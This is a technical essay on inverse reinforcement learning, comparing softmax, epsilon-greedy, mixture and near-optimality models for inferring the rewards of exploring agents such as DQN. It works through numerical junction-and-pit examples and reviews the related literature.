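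These results support discounting bad demonstrations, but neither test used demonstrations like those of an epsilon-greedy agent. The noisy demonstrators in the gridworlds followed a softmax, so even at a reliability of 0.1, an action worth 10 less than another was e times less likely to be chosen. Zheng and colleagues also simplified the model for these experiments by giving each trajectory a single reliability. An epsilon-greedy agent takes random steps throughout every trajectory, so no trajectory would stand out as unreliable.

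The version with one reliability per action helps at the junction. Averaged over the Laplace prior, the probability of a fall into the severe pit is about 2.5%, compared with 7 in a million under a softmax with β = 1. One fall now favours the mild pit by about 4 to 1 instead of 7,650 to 1. Over a typical record, the evidence goes from favouring the mild pit by 0.17 nats per step to favouring the severe one by about 0.05. The observer reaches the right answer here, but for a bad reason. The robot would behave identically with either pit, and the evidence for the severe one comes from the softmax part of the model, in which consistent steps north are still more probable when the alternatives are worse.

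### What random steps can say about bad outcomes

A pure epsilon-greedy likelihood depends on the reward only through the best action in each state. A defender of the softmax can object that this discards much of what an observer wants to know, such as whether a pit is a nuisance or a catastrophe. People infer a great deal about this from the mistakes that others avoid.

This robot behaves identically under any two rewards with the same best actions, so an observer loses no information by treating those rewards as equivalent. If a softmax observer seems to tell the rewards apart, the difference comes from the noise model.

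The sizes of rewards do affect which action is best in other situations, and there the epsilon-greedy likelihood is more sensitive to them than the softmax likelihood. Suppose the robot faces the lever again, with a 1 in 10 chance of a fall, and leaves with nothing. If the pit were worth −1, pulling the lever would be worth 0.8, so the robot should have pulled it. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, this refusal favours a pit worth −10 over one worth −1 by 19 to 1. An observer who assumes softmax noise with β = 1 would get odds of only 1.7 to 1, because if the pit is worth −10 the two options are almost equally good and a softmax agent would choose between them almost at random.

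The objection is stronger when the agent is less likely to make worse errors. If a person often confuses similar options but rarely makes a disastrous choice, those errors are evidence about the person's values, and a pure epsilon-greedy likelihood would miss it. A softmax mixed with a uniform distribution can use that evidence while still allowing for lapses.

The epsilon-greedy likelihood is also hard to maximise with gradient methods, because it stays constant as the reward changes until some best action changes, and then it jumps. *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating* addresses the same problem for an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, replacing the maximum with a softmax at a fixed temperature to make the model differentiable. The same replacement works for IRL if the observer fixes a large β and keeps the uniform component for random steps.

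### When λ, β and the reward cannot be separated

Behaviour alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, since only their product matters. The uniform share adds a second ambiguity. In the corridor beyond the east exit, where the action gap is 1, the robot takes the coin 95% of the time and otherwise leaves with nothing. An observer who knows the reward but has watched only the corridor must estimate both λ and β from that one frequency. All three pairs below fit it exactly, but they give different predictions for what the robot would do if the gap were 10.

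| λ | β | Errors in the corridor | Predicted errors with a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 5% | about 2 in 10 trillion |
| 0.05 | 3.61 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | infinite | 5% | 5% |

More visits to the corridor won't help, because the observer needs to see the robot make choices with different gaps in value between the options, including gaps so large that only a random step would produce an error.

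Psychologists learned this from their own data. According to the website of the Palamedes Toolbox, a package for fitting such curves, researchers very often estimate a lapse rate without having tested people on items easy enough to reveal it. Wichmann and Hill (2000) claimed in *The psychometric function I* that estimates are essentially unbiased once the lapse rate is free to vary. When Prins tried to replicate this, he found systematic biases, especially when an adaptive procedure had chosen the items. One remedy, described in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, is to include "catch trials", a fixed share of items so easy that any error is probably a lapse. An observer could test the robot the same way, by placing it where one action is far better than the rest and counting its errors.

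If the reward is also unknown and the observer can choose any values, even the junction isn't enough to determine λ. The robot takes each wrong exit 2.5% of the time. A softmax with no uniform share fits these frequencies perfectly if the gap in value between the right exit and each wrong one is 3.61/β. The fit is also perfect with λ = 0.05 and gaps of 4.29/β, or with λ = 0.1 and infinite gaps. However, every action must have a probability of at least λ/n, so the 2.5% frequency rules out any λ above 0.1, whatever the reward.

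Estimating the reward and β together becomes feasible when something else narrows the choice. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this by putting a prior on each. The prior on the reward discourages extreme values, which constrains the scale. In one experiment on a 24 × 24 grid, their demonstrators picked uniformly among all actions whose Q-values were within some tolerance of the best. At every tolerance tested, policies based on the inferred rewards lost less value than those from a version with β fixed at 1. But those demonstrators never took a disastrous action, so the experiment doesn't show that a fitted β can cope with random steps, which it failed to do at the junction.

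More flexible models need stronger constraints. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator a separate β and a separate bias in how they perceive the reward. In gridworlds, the policies they learned did about 30% better on average than those from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. They acknowledge that rewards other than the true one can also maximise their likelihood, and that the likelihood allows a shared reward of zero with all the preferences moved into the individual biases. To discourage this, they penalise large biases when they use neural networks.

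A free λ also makes it easy for the observer to blame a poor fit on random steps. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* explains that, in experiments on people, leaving out a lapse rate makes a person's strategy look worse than it is when they sometimes guess, but including one can make a bad strategy look like a good one with lapses. Its solution is a prior that limits the lapse rate. Sometimes the extra parameter isn't needed. In *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology*, adding lapses to a softmax model of people's choices made its predictions slightly worse, by less than the standard error, and the final model left them out. The case for a uniform share is therefore much stronger for an agent known to explore at random than for a person.

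### Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who assumes no noise model can't learn both an agent's reward and its way of making mistakes from behaviour alone. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward R and a planner p, where p is any function that turns rewards into policies. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

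Their first theorem is almost trivial. For any policy π and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, for example the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. Every reward is therefore compatible with everything the agent does, even if the observer knows its policy exactly. Unlike the ambiguity about the pit, this one may remain even if the observer watches the agent in more environments.

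The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and show that this doesn't help. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward yields it. A few extra lines of code can then turn the policy into a degenerate pair, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. For a robot that always goes north at the junction, these are:

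- a planner that goes north regardless, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the robot does;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the robot does.

The same reasoning applies to the true pair. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by almost nothing. For example, describing a coin-collecting robot as hating coins and seeking what it hates is about as simple as describing it as wanting coins and seeking what it wants.

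The proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples of human bias. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about rewards or rationality that don't come from the observations.

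The mixture model makes such assumptions. It requires β to be at least zero, so that better actions are never less likely than worse ones, and the random steps to be uniform. Together, these requirements exclude the first and third degenerate pairs. If β could be negative, flipping the signs of β and the reward together would leave every probability unchanged.

Orseau and colleagues' closed form can lose this protection because its ε runs from 0 to 1, and above (n − 1)/n it describes an agent that takes its best action less often than chance. With two actions, the formula gives the same value for k matches out of N as for N − k. If the robot takes the corridor's coin on 38 visits out of 40, the hypotheses "it wants the coin" and "it wants to leave with nothing" are therefore equally likely. The standard definition of ε prevents this because it always gives the best action a probability of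 at least 1/n.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, whose planner nobody can inspect. An observer of a DQN-style agent may be able to read in its training code that the agent takes the action it values most, except when it explores by choosing an action uniformly at random. The observer then knows the planner and doesn't need to use simplicity to infer it.

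## The case for assuming only near-optimality

An observer who cannot read the robot's training code may still have good reason to think that the robot performs well. The near-optimality model assumes only that the value of the agent's policy is within some tolerance δ of the best possible value, and it has no formula for individual actions. The lost value could come from random steps, a mistaken estimate of what lies down the corridor, or anything else.

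In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) call a fixed form for the policy, such as the softmax, "rather awkward and hard to justify". They find it more natural to put a prior on how close to optimal the policy is. They designed the method for several demonstrators with different goals, but it works the same way for one. They had already suggested the idea in a footnote to their other 2011 paper, where they otherwise kept the softmax.

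### From actions to a policy, and from the policy to rewards

A softmax observer works from candidate rewards to policies. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf go the other way:

1. Put a prior on policies and update it on the observed steps D. At the junction this only means counting exits, and no reward is involved yet.
2. For each policy π and tolerance δ, find the set of rewards under which π loses less than δ.
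3. Put a prior on δ, and average over both δ and the policies.

The set in step 2 is

𝓡(π, δ) = { R : max_s [ V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s) ] < δ }

where V*_R(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under the best policy for R, and V^π_R(s) is the same quantity under π. Within the set, each reward keeps its prior weight, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Rewards outside it get zero. The posterior is then

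P(R | D) = ∫∫ P(R | π, δ) p(δ) dδ dP(π | D)

To compute this, the observer draws K policies from the posterior in step 1, lists the candidate rewards and fills in a loss matrix:

L_ij = max_s [ V*(s) − V^πᵢ(s) ], with both values computed for reward R_j

The set of acceptable rewards changes only when δ passes one of these losses, so the integral over δ becomes a finite sum. With an exponential prior on the tolerance, p(δ) = c·exp(−cδ), which has mean 1/c, the interval between neighbouring losses ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ has weight exp(−cℓ₁) − exp(−cℓ₂).

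Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also bound the error that comes from using only K sampled policies. For a finite list of rewards with values between 0 and 1, the expected error in the value function is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 policies, this is about 0.70, on a scale where values can reach 20. With a million policies, it falls to 0.08. The theorem covers only the sampling error, so it doesn't guarantee that the posterior is close to the true reward.

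### Three candidate rewards at the junction

Suppose the observer has seen ten steps north and considers two policies. One is the exploring robot's real policy, with ε = 0.1 at the junction and in the corridor. The other always goes north, and would always take the corridor's coin. Ten steps north have probability 0.46 under the first policy and 1 under the second. If the observer starts with even odds, it ends up giving 31% to the real policy and 69% to the other.

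There are three candidate rewards: the true one, the same reward with a pit worth only −1, and the false candidate that misled the softmax observer, with values of 0.9, 1, 0 and −1 for north, east, south and west. The loss matrix is

| Policy | Posterior | True reward | Mild pit | Corridor best, mild pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores | 31% | 0.304 | 0.079 | 0.169 |
| Always north | 69% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

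For the exploring policy with a mean tolerance of 1, no candidate qualifies if δ is below 0.079. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so the observer has to discard that part of the prior and rescale the rest. Only the mild pit qualifies when δ is between 0.079 and 0.169, a range that holds 9% of the rescaled prior. Both candidates with a mild pit qualify over the next 12%, and all three candidates qualify over the last 80%. Dividing the probability in each range equally among the qualifying candidates gives the mild pit 41%, the corridor candidate 32% and the true reward 27%.

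For the policy that always goes north, the same calculation gives 35%, 30% and 35%. Weighting the two policies by their posteriors gives 37% for the mild pit, 32% for the true reward and 31% for the corridor candidate, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the ten steps.

More steps don't help much. As the record grows, the observer becomes sure of the exploring policy, and the posterior settles at 41%, 32% and 27%, with the true reward least likely. The odds for the corridor candidate over the true reward never exceed about 1.2 to 1, whereas the softmax observer's odds kept growing.

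### A learner on a five-state chain

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their near-optimality method on a reinforcement learner that explored epsilon-greedily with ε = 0.01. Its task was a chain of five states with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other, and the discount factor was 0.95. They compared the method with a version that assumed a softmax and put a prior on β, and measured how much value the resulting policies lost, averaged over 1,000 runs.

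In a further test on the five-state chain, with longer demonstrations, the near-optimality method consistently outperformed copying the demonstrator, while the softmax version converged slowly. This difference may not be due to the softmax model itself, because the two versions also used different sampling methods. The near-optimality version drew its policies directly from the posterior. The softmax version drew rewards and values of β from the prior and weighted each draw by its likelihood. With long demonstrations, nearly every draw has negligible weight, so the estimate depends on a handful of them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe the softmax sampler as very inefficient in this case, and a better one might have removed the difference.

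The task was also undemanding, because with two actions and ε = 0.01 the learner takes a non-greedy step only about once in 200, and the chain contains nothing like the pit. The experiment shows that the method can get a good policy from a learner that explores little, but not which model would have inferred the learner's reward more accurately. The larger experiment, on random MDPs, used softmax demonstrators and tested only the softmax versions.

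### A penalty that applies once

Researchers call a policy "ε-optimal" when it loses at most ε in value. This ε is easy to confuse with the exploration rate, which is the share of steps on which the agent explores. The reward determines how much value the agent loses at a given exploration rate.

| Robot | Exploration rate | Value lost at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Explores, pit worth −1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
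| Explores, pit worth −10 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Explores, pit worth −100 | 0.1 | 2.55 |
| Explores rarely, pit worth −10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Always goes east | 0 | 0.10 |

The last robot never explores, but it slightly overrates the corridor and so loses more than an exploring robot does beside a mild pit.

The first two rows show why the near-optimality model also leans towards mild penalties. The two robots act identically, but the loss is smaller by 0.025 × 9 = 0.225 if the pit is mild, and a smaller loss fits more values of δ. Suppose only the severe and the mild pit are in question, with equal prior weights. Once δ is large enough to admit the mild pit, it admits the severe one too with probability exp(−0.225c), and the two then share the weight equally. The odds in favour of the mild pit are therefore

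2·exp(0.225c) − 1

or about 1.5 to 1 with a mean tolerance of 1, and 18 to 1 with a mean tolerance of 0.1.

The number of observed steps doesn't appear in this formula. The prior applies once, to the policy as a whole, so further observation only makes the observer surer of what the policy is. Under a softmax, the same difference of 0.225 is multiplied by β and counted on every visit, so N visits contribute Nβ × 0.225 nats. The softmax observer therefore reaches roughly the same conclusions as a near-optimality observer with c = Nβ, whose mean tolerance is 1/(Nβ). With β = 2.84 and 1,000 visits, that tolerance is 0.00035, which is unreasonably small for a robot that has fallen into a pit about 25 times.

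A single fall also shifts the odds much less than it did under the softmax. If the observer starts with a uniform prior over the four exit probabilities and a mean tolerance of 1, a 40-step record without a fall gives odds of 1.4 to 1 for the mild pit, and a record with one fall gives 1.9 to 1.

Even odds would still be the right answer, and an epsilon-greedy likelihood gives them. The near-optimality model also ignores evidence that such a likelihood, or a mixture, would use. The robot goes north far more often than east, and that should be enough to tell which of the two it prefers. But if the corridor were the better exit by 0.1, going north every time would lose only 0.1, which is within a tolerance of 1, so the model can't rule out that the robot prefers the corridor. An observer who wants to know the robot's favourite exit, and has good evidence of how it explores, should therefore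 use another model.

### Sets of rewards for imperfect agents

Later researchers have mostly dropped the prior and kept the sets. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, suppose that the observer sees one optimal agent and several worse ones, and knows a limit on how much value each of the worse ones loses. Racing teams, for instance, can watch professionals, test drivers and juniors. The optimal agent reveals which actions are best. The others limit how bad the remaining actions can be:

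action gap of a in s ≤ δ / (expected discounted visits to s × π(a|s))

An argmax robot at the junction would show that north is best. If the observer also knew that the exploring robot loses at most 0.5, then its 2.5% rate of falls would imply a gap of at most 0.5/0.025 = 20, so the pit could be no worse than −19. This is a sensible use of random steps, because a robot that falls in once every 40 visits and still loses little cannot be facing an unlimited penalty. But the assumption limits only how bad the pit can be, not how mild, and it sets no limit for an action that none of the worse agents takes. Poiani and colleagues also prove that the set takes more samples to estimate when some actions are rare, because the observer has to learn how rare they are.

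Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, allow a lower limit on the loss as well as an upper one, which can remove the bias towards mild pits. If the observer knew the values of the other exits and that the robot loses between 0.2 and 0.4, the observer could infer that the pit is worth between −13.9 and −5.9. But it is hard to find out that the robot loses at least 0.2 without already knowing its reward.

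They also prove that, even when the rewards and the environment have a simple linear structure, any method that reliably estimates the whole set must, in the worst case, query the agent's behaviour at least as many times as there are states. This is because one unexpected action in one unvisited state can change which rewards belong to the set. Video games have too many states for this to be feasible.

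Their solution is to grade rewards, an idea that *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) introduced for optimal agents. Suppose someone always eats a muffin when cake and soup are also on offer. This choice is a mistake under a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, and also under a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, so a strict set excludes both rewards. But the choice loses 0.01 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so the first describes the eater far better. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm takes one reward at a time, estimates this loss and reports whether it is below a threshold. For an imperfect agent, it measures how far the loss lies outside the permitted range. The number of samples it needs no longer depends on the number of states when the environment has the linear structure, but the observer must supply the rewards to test.

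An observer may have no optimal agent to watch. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator its own tolerance and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its tolerance of optimal. These conditions are all linear in the reward and an auxiliary value function, so a standard solver can handle them. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it.

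They tested this in a 20 × 20 gridworld with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about one shortcut and ignored the rest. They measured how much value truly optimal behaviour would lose under the inferred reward. The average loss was 0.39 with one demonstrator and 0.04 with 20. A maximum-entropy method's loss barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55, because it fitted a reward to the pooled behaviour, in which most demonstrators missed most of the shortcuts. This is good evidence for assuming only near-optimality when errors come from ignorance, but an exploring robot errs at random everywhere, so watching 20 copies of it would add 20 identical conditions.

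The set also contains constant rewards, which fit any behaviour, as they do under the optimality model. To choose a single reward, Kim and colleagues maximise the difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a poor baseline policy, such as random choice. At a junction where each exit has its own reward, and the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 as in their theory, this rule gives north 1 and the other three exits 0, provided the tolerance is at least 0.075. The pit and the corridor come out equally bad, as they did under several of the earlier methods. This tie comes from the selection rule, since the set also contains rewards that differ between the two.

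### Choosing the tolerance

The width of the set depends almost entirely on δ. Suppose the observer knows the exploring robot's policy and the values of every exit except the pit.

| δ | Pit values that qualify |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9 to 1.07 |
| 0.5 | −17.9 to 1.5 |
| 1 | −37.9 to 2.0 |

A tolerance of 0.1 excludes the true value of −10, and more data can't correct this. The optimality model fails in the same way, but sooner, after a single exploratory step. A tolerance of 1 keeps the true value but can't rule out that the robot would like the pit twice as much as the coin. A prior on δ softens the cut-off, but someone still has to choose the prior's mean.

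The observer must fix the size of the rewards before choosing a tolerance such as 0.5, because losses grow in proportion to the rewards. Losses also add up over time. A robot that lost 0.30 at every step of an endless task would lose 30 in total with γ = 0.99. When the tolerances are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while checking how well the result performs. They leave a more principled method to future work.

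Economists have met the same problem in auctions. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) uses an advertiser's bids to infer what a click is worth to them, without assuming that bidders have already worked out the best strategy. It assumes only low regret, meaning that the bidder did almost as well as the best fixed bid would have done in hindsight. Analysts rarely know how low the regret is, so the paper treats it as a second unknown and computes every pair of value and regret that fits the bids. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) sets up the problem the same way and selects the pair with the lowest regret.

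Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, compared such estimates with the true values, which they had assigned themselves. 120 people bid in simulated auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Choosing the value with the lowest regret was at least as accurate as the standard methods, which assume an equilibrium, but all the methods did badly for players with low assigned values. These players kept overbidding, and the lowest group lost more than half of what they could have earned, compared with less than 6% for the highest group.

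The lowest-regret rule selects the goal under which the agent did best, which is risky when the agent makes mistakes on purpose. At the junction, the exploring robot's loss falls as the assumed value of the pit rises, reaching a minimum of about 0.03 when the pit is worth 1. Using this rule, we would therefore infer that the robot values falling into the pit exactly as much as collecting the northern coin.

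## How trained value-based agents really depart from the best action

So far, we have assumed that the exploring robot has an exploration rate of exactly 0.1 and correct Q-values, which makes its mistakes uniform. Defenders of the three views first disagree about whether trained agents are like this. The papers that introduced these agents show that random steps don't depend on the action gap, but that the rate of these steps varies widely and they sometimes come in long runs. The agents also make mistakes because their learned Q-values are wrong, mostly when choosing between actions with nearly equal values.

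### Exploration rates in training and evaluation

Mnih and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training, held it there for the remaining nine million, and used 0.05 to evaluate the trained agent. Later agents explore much less. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced a variant called Double DQN, which scored higher after they cut ε to 0.01 in training and 0.001 in evaluation. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) still used those two values. With 18 actions, an agent takes a non-greedy action about once in 21 decisions at an evaluation rate of 0.05 and about once in 1,060 at 0.001, so a modern agent under evaluation is much closer to the argmax robot than to the exploring one.

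An observer also has to know which actions the agent chose. In most games, Mnih and colleagues' agent chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it on the frames between, so someone working from video would count each random action four times. Nagarajan and colleagues used "sticky actions", a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Under this setting, a record of the actions carried out contains departures that the agent never chose.

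Some systems have no single exploration rate. Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, trained one network on the experience of 360 copies of the agent, called actors, playing in parallel. Actor i kept a fixed rate of

εᵢ = 0.4^(1 + 7i/359), with i running from 0 to 359

so the rates ran from 0.4 down to about 0.0007, with a mean of about 0.06. If an actor with the highest rate stood at the junction, each step north would favour "north is best" over "east is best" by 7 to 1. The same step by the actor with the lowest rate would favour it by about 6,100 to 1. An observer who pools the records and assumes the mean rate will trust the first actor's steps too much and the last one's too little.

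### Random steps that come in runs

A random step in an open room usually has little effect, because the next greedy step undoes it. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) therefore has the agent repeat each randomly drawn action for n steps, where n is drawn with probability proportional to 1/n². About 61% of these runs last one step, but a few last for hundreds. Repeating actions this way improved performance on games that are hard to explore, with little or no loss on the rest.

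The change violates the independence assumption behind every likelihood in the earlier sections. Suppose an agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 takes the same wrong action ten times in a row. From a given starting point, ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration would produce that sequence about once in 10 quadrillion attempts, while exploration with repeated actions would produce it about once in 600. An observer who assumed ordinary exploration would therefore conclude that the agent wanted to go that way.

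The ε in the code is also now the chance of starting an exploratory run, not the share of exploratory steps. When Dabney and colleagues capped runs at 100 steps, the average run lasted between three and four steps, so a setting of 0.01 makes 3% to 4% of all steps exploratory.

### Noise in the network's weights

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, dropped ε. In their version of DQN, each weight in the final layers is μ + σ × noise, where μ and σ are both learned during training. The agent draws new noise before every action and then takes the action with the highest resulting Q-value.

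This resembles the economists' derivation of the softmax, in which a random shock changes the choice only when it outweighs the difference in value. Suppose each exit's value at the junction receives an independent, normally distributed shock with standard deviation 0.2. The robot would then go east on 36% of its visits and south on fewer than 1 in 4,000, and would practically never enter the pit. With normal shocks, large mistakes are even rarer than a softmax fitted to the small ones would predict.

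In a real network, the shocks to different actions share weights, and their size depends on the state and on how far training has shrunk σ. A softmax would need a different β in each state to match this variation. Still, it describes a noisy network much better than it describes an epsilon-greedy agent.

### Errors in the learned Q-values

Ordinary DQN agents also act on noisy values, though nobody adds the noise on purpose. Their greedy action has the highest learned Q-value but may not be the best under Q*.

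The maximum in the Q-learning target is one source of error. If several estimates are slightly wrong, the highest is likely to be one that is too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider a state where all actions are equally good and the errors are uniform between −1 and 1. With m actions, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for 18. The target then carries this error into the estimates for earlier states.

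Overestimating values can change an agent's choices only if the size of the error varies. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values by varying amounts in all 49 games they tested, and that in some games its scores fell as the overestimation began. Double DQN reduces the problem by choosing the best next action with the current network and evaluating it with an older copy. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the two networks remain correlated, so some overestimation persists. Their method trains two Q-functions, each of which supplies the other's targets. It reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

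Errors like these matter most when actions are nearly tied. Suppose training leaves an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of the robot's four Q-values. The arithmetic is the same as for the noisy network, so the corridor's Q-value exceeds the northern coin's with a probability of 36%, and the pit's almost never does. But these errors don't change after training, so if we train many robots, 36% of them will go east on every greedy step, whereas a single robot with the noisy network goes east on 36% of its visits.

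An observer who treats such visits as independent will become certain of the wrong reward. After 100 steps east, the softmax, epsilon-greedy and mixture likelihoods all favour a reward that makes the corridor best, although the record contains only one error, repeated 100 times. The near-optimality model avoids this, because preferring the corridor loses the robot only 0.1, no matter how many times it is observed. Data from several separately trained agents would also help, since separate training runs produce different errors. Data from more states helps less reliably, because a network that misjudges one state often misjudges similar ones.

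Going east is an error only relative to the training reward. The robot is correctly pursuing the goal implied by its learned Q-values.

### How often the greedy action changes

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single training update changes a network's greedy (highest-valued) action. They compared the network with its copy from one update earlier, on states drawn from the replay memory. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a different design. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

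Most changes in the greedy action don't improve the agent. Over a training run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. In Pong, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states after the agent had reached arguably optimal play. Schaul and colleagues think the most likely cause is noisy updates combined with a deep network in which every update can affect every state. When they replaced the deep network with a linear one, the changes dropped sharply. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes this churn as a change in the network's outputs for states that were not in the training batch.

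Some evidence suggests that churn is concentrated on near-ties, which would support the softmax model. A training method designed to widen the action gaps reduced churn substantially. In Catch, a toy game small enough to compute Q* exactly, late changes were concentrated in states where the action gap was zero, such as when the ball is still high and the next move hardly matters. Changes in the critical states became steadily rarer.

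The Atari results are less clear. Most changes there were between actions with different effects, and when Schaul and colleagues gave an agent three copies of every action, it did not switch mainly among the copies. Changes could still be linked to small value gaps, because two actions can have different effects and nearly equal values. But nobody knows Q* for these games, so only the Catch result compares changes with true gaps. The evidence gives some support for using the softmax to model errors in an agent's value estimates, but none for using it to model random steps.

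Churn also adds variation to a training record. Schaul and colleagues set ε to 0 after a short initial phase, and Double DQN still learned well in many games because its changing preferences varied its actions enough. When they also made the agent act on an old, rarely updated copy of the network, performance often collapsed. With ε at 0.01, then, random steps account for only part of the variation. An observer who models only those steps will mistake a change in the network for a change of goal, or for a surprising number of random steps. After training stops, the network no longer changes, so whichever action happened to rank highest in a state keeps that rank.

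### Agents that plan around their own exploration

Even an agent with perfectly accurate values can have a favourite action that isn't the best under Q*. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it learns the value of acting greedily while the agent explores. SARSA, a related "on-policy" method, uses the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, random or not, so it learns what an action is worth to an agent that will keep exploring.

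In the standard example, cliff walking, a robot must cross a grid beside a cliff. With Q-learning, the robot learns the shortest route, along the edge, and sometimes falls off when it takes a random step. With SARSA, it learns a longer route further from the edge.

A small numerical example with the pit shows the effect. A short path runs through two cells on the pit's edge to a coin worth 1, and a long path runs through four safe cells to an identical coin. The robot has four actions in each cell. One moves it forward, another drops it into the pit if it is in an edge cell, and the rest leave it where it is. As before, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1.

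| Path | Value without further mistakes (Q*) | Value with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Short, pit worth −10 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Short, pit worth −1 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Long | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The Q-learning robot prefers the short path however deep the pit is. The SARSA robot takes the long path if the pit is worth less than about −2.8, so its choice gives information about the penalty, but only to an observer who knows about the on-policy training. Under Q* the short path is best for any pit, so an observer who assumes Q* must explain the detour with an invented reward, such as a dislike of the edge cells. The robustness theorem's guarantee for the softmax also fails here, because it requires the agent's most frequent action to be optimal, and the detour is not optimal under Q*.

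DQN is off-policy, but some of its successors lie between off-policy and on-policy learning. Horgan and colleagues' target adds up the rewards from several actual steps, then adds an estimate of the later rewards, without correcting for random steps along the way. A fall caused by a random step therefore lowers the estimated value of the actions just before it, and the agent learns some of SARSA's caution. Dabney and colleagues' version of R2D2 directly uses a method related to SARSA.

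### Agents observed while they learn

An agent's policy changes during training, even apart from churn, but every model so far assumes that it stays fixed. Halfway through Mnih and colleagues' initial schedule, ε is 0.55. With four actions, an agent whose greedy action is the true best one then picks it only about 4 times as often as any other action, compared with 37 times as often once ε reaches 0.1. An observer can correct for this by using the value of ε at each step. It is harder to correct for an agent that hasn't yet learned which actions lead to reward.

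Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested what happens when an observer ignores learning. Their simulated Q-learners moved around a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two rewards, and the observer had to pick the true reward from 25 candidates. An observer who treated the learner as a softmax agent with a fixed policy assigned the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. The earliest attempts misled the observer most. An observer who modelled the learning usually did well, even with the wrong settings for the learning algorithm.

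Watching a learner can even reveal more than watching an expert. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, two actions each yield an apple or a banana, and at the highest noise level the choice of action doesn't affect which fruit the agent gets. An agent that knew this would choose at random and reveal nothing about its preference. A learner that likes apples tends to repeat an action that has just produced one, so an observer can infer its preference from when it switches actions.

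These learners chose their actions by softmax, so the experiment doesn't show how large the error would be for an epsilon-greedy agent. The cause would be the same, though, because an agent that hasn't yet found the coin has no reason to head for it.

### What an observer can find out from the machine

Unlike someone studying a person, an observer with an artificial agent's training code can look up its exploration rule, ε and its schedule, the number of actors, any repetition of random actions, and the learning target.

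The observer can also delete the exploratory steps from the record. The agent decides whether to explore by a random draw independent of the values, so deleting these steps doesn't bias the remaining choices, which are all greedy. DQN's replay memory doesn't record which steps were exploratory, so an engineer has to add a marker or recompute the greedy action from a saved network. Deleting steps because they look like mistakes would be circular, since identifying a mistake requires knowing the reward the observer is trying to infer.

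If the agent is still available, setting ε to 0 is simpler, but a greedy agent plays a deterministic game the same way every time. Van Hasselt and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by starting each game from 100 positions taken from a human expert's play. An observer could do the same to see the agent's choices in more states.

Finally, the observer can read the Q-values to see how strongly the network ranks one action above another, which greedy behaviour doesn't reveal. Nagarajan and colleagues' agent acts on the averages of its two Q-functions, so those are the values to read. Van Hasselt and colleagues show how to test the values by running the agent and comparing the rewards it collects with its estimates. An observer could force a particular action first and then let the agent continue greedily, to estimate how much reward this agent would actually lose by taking that action.

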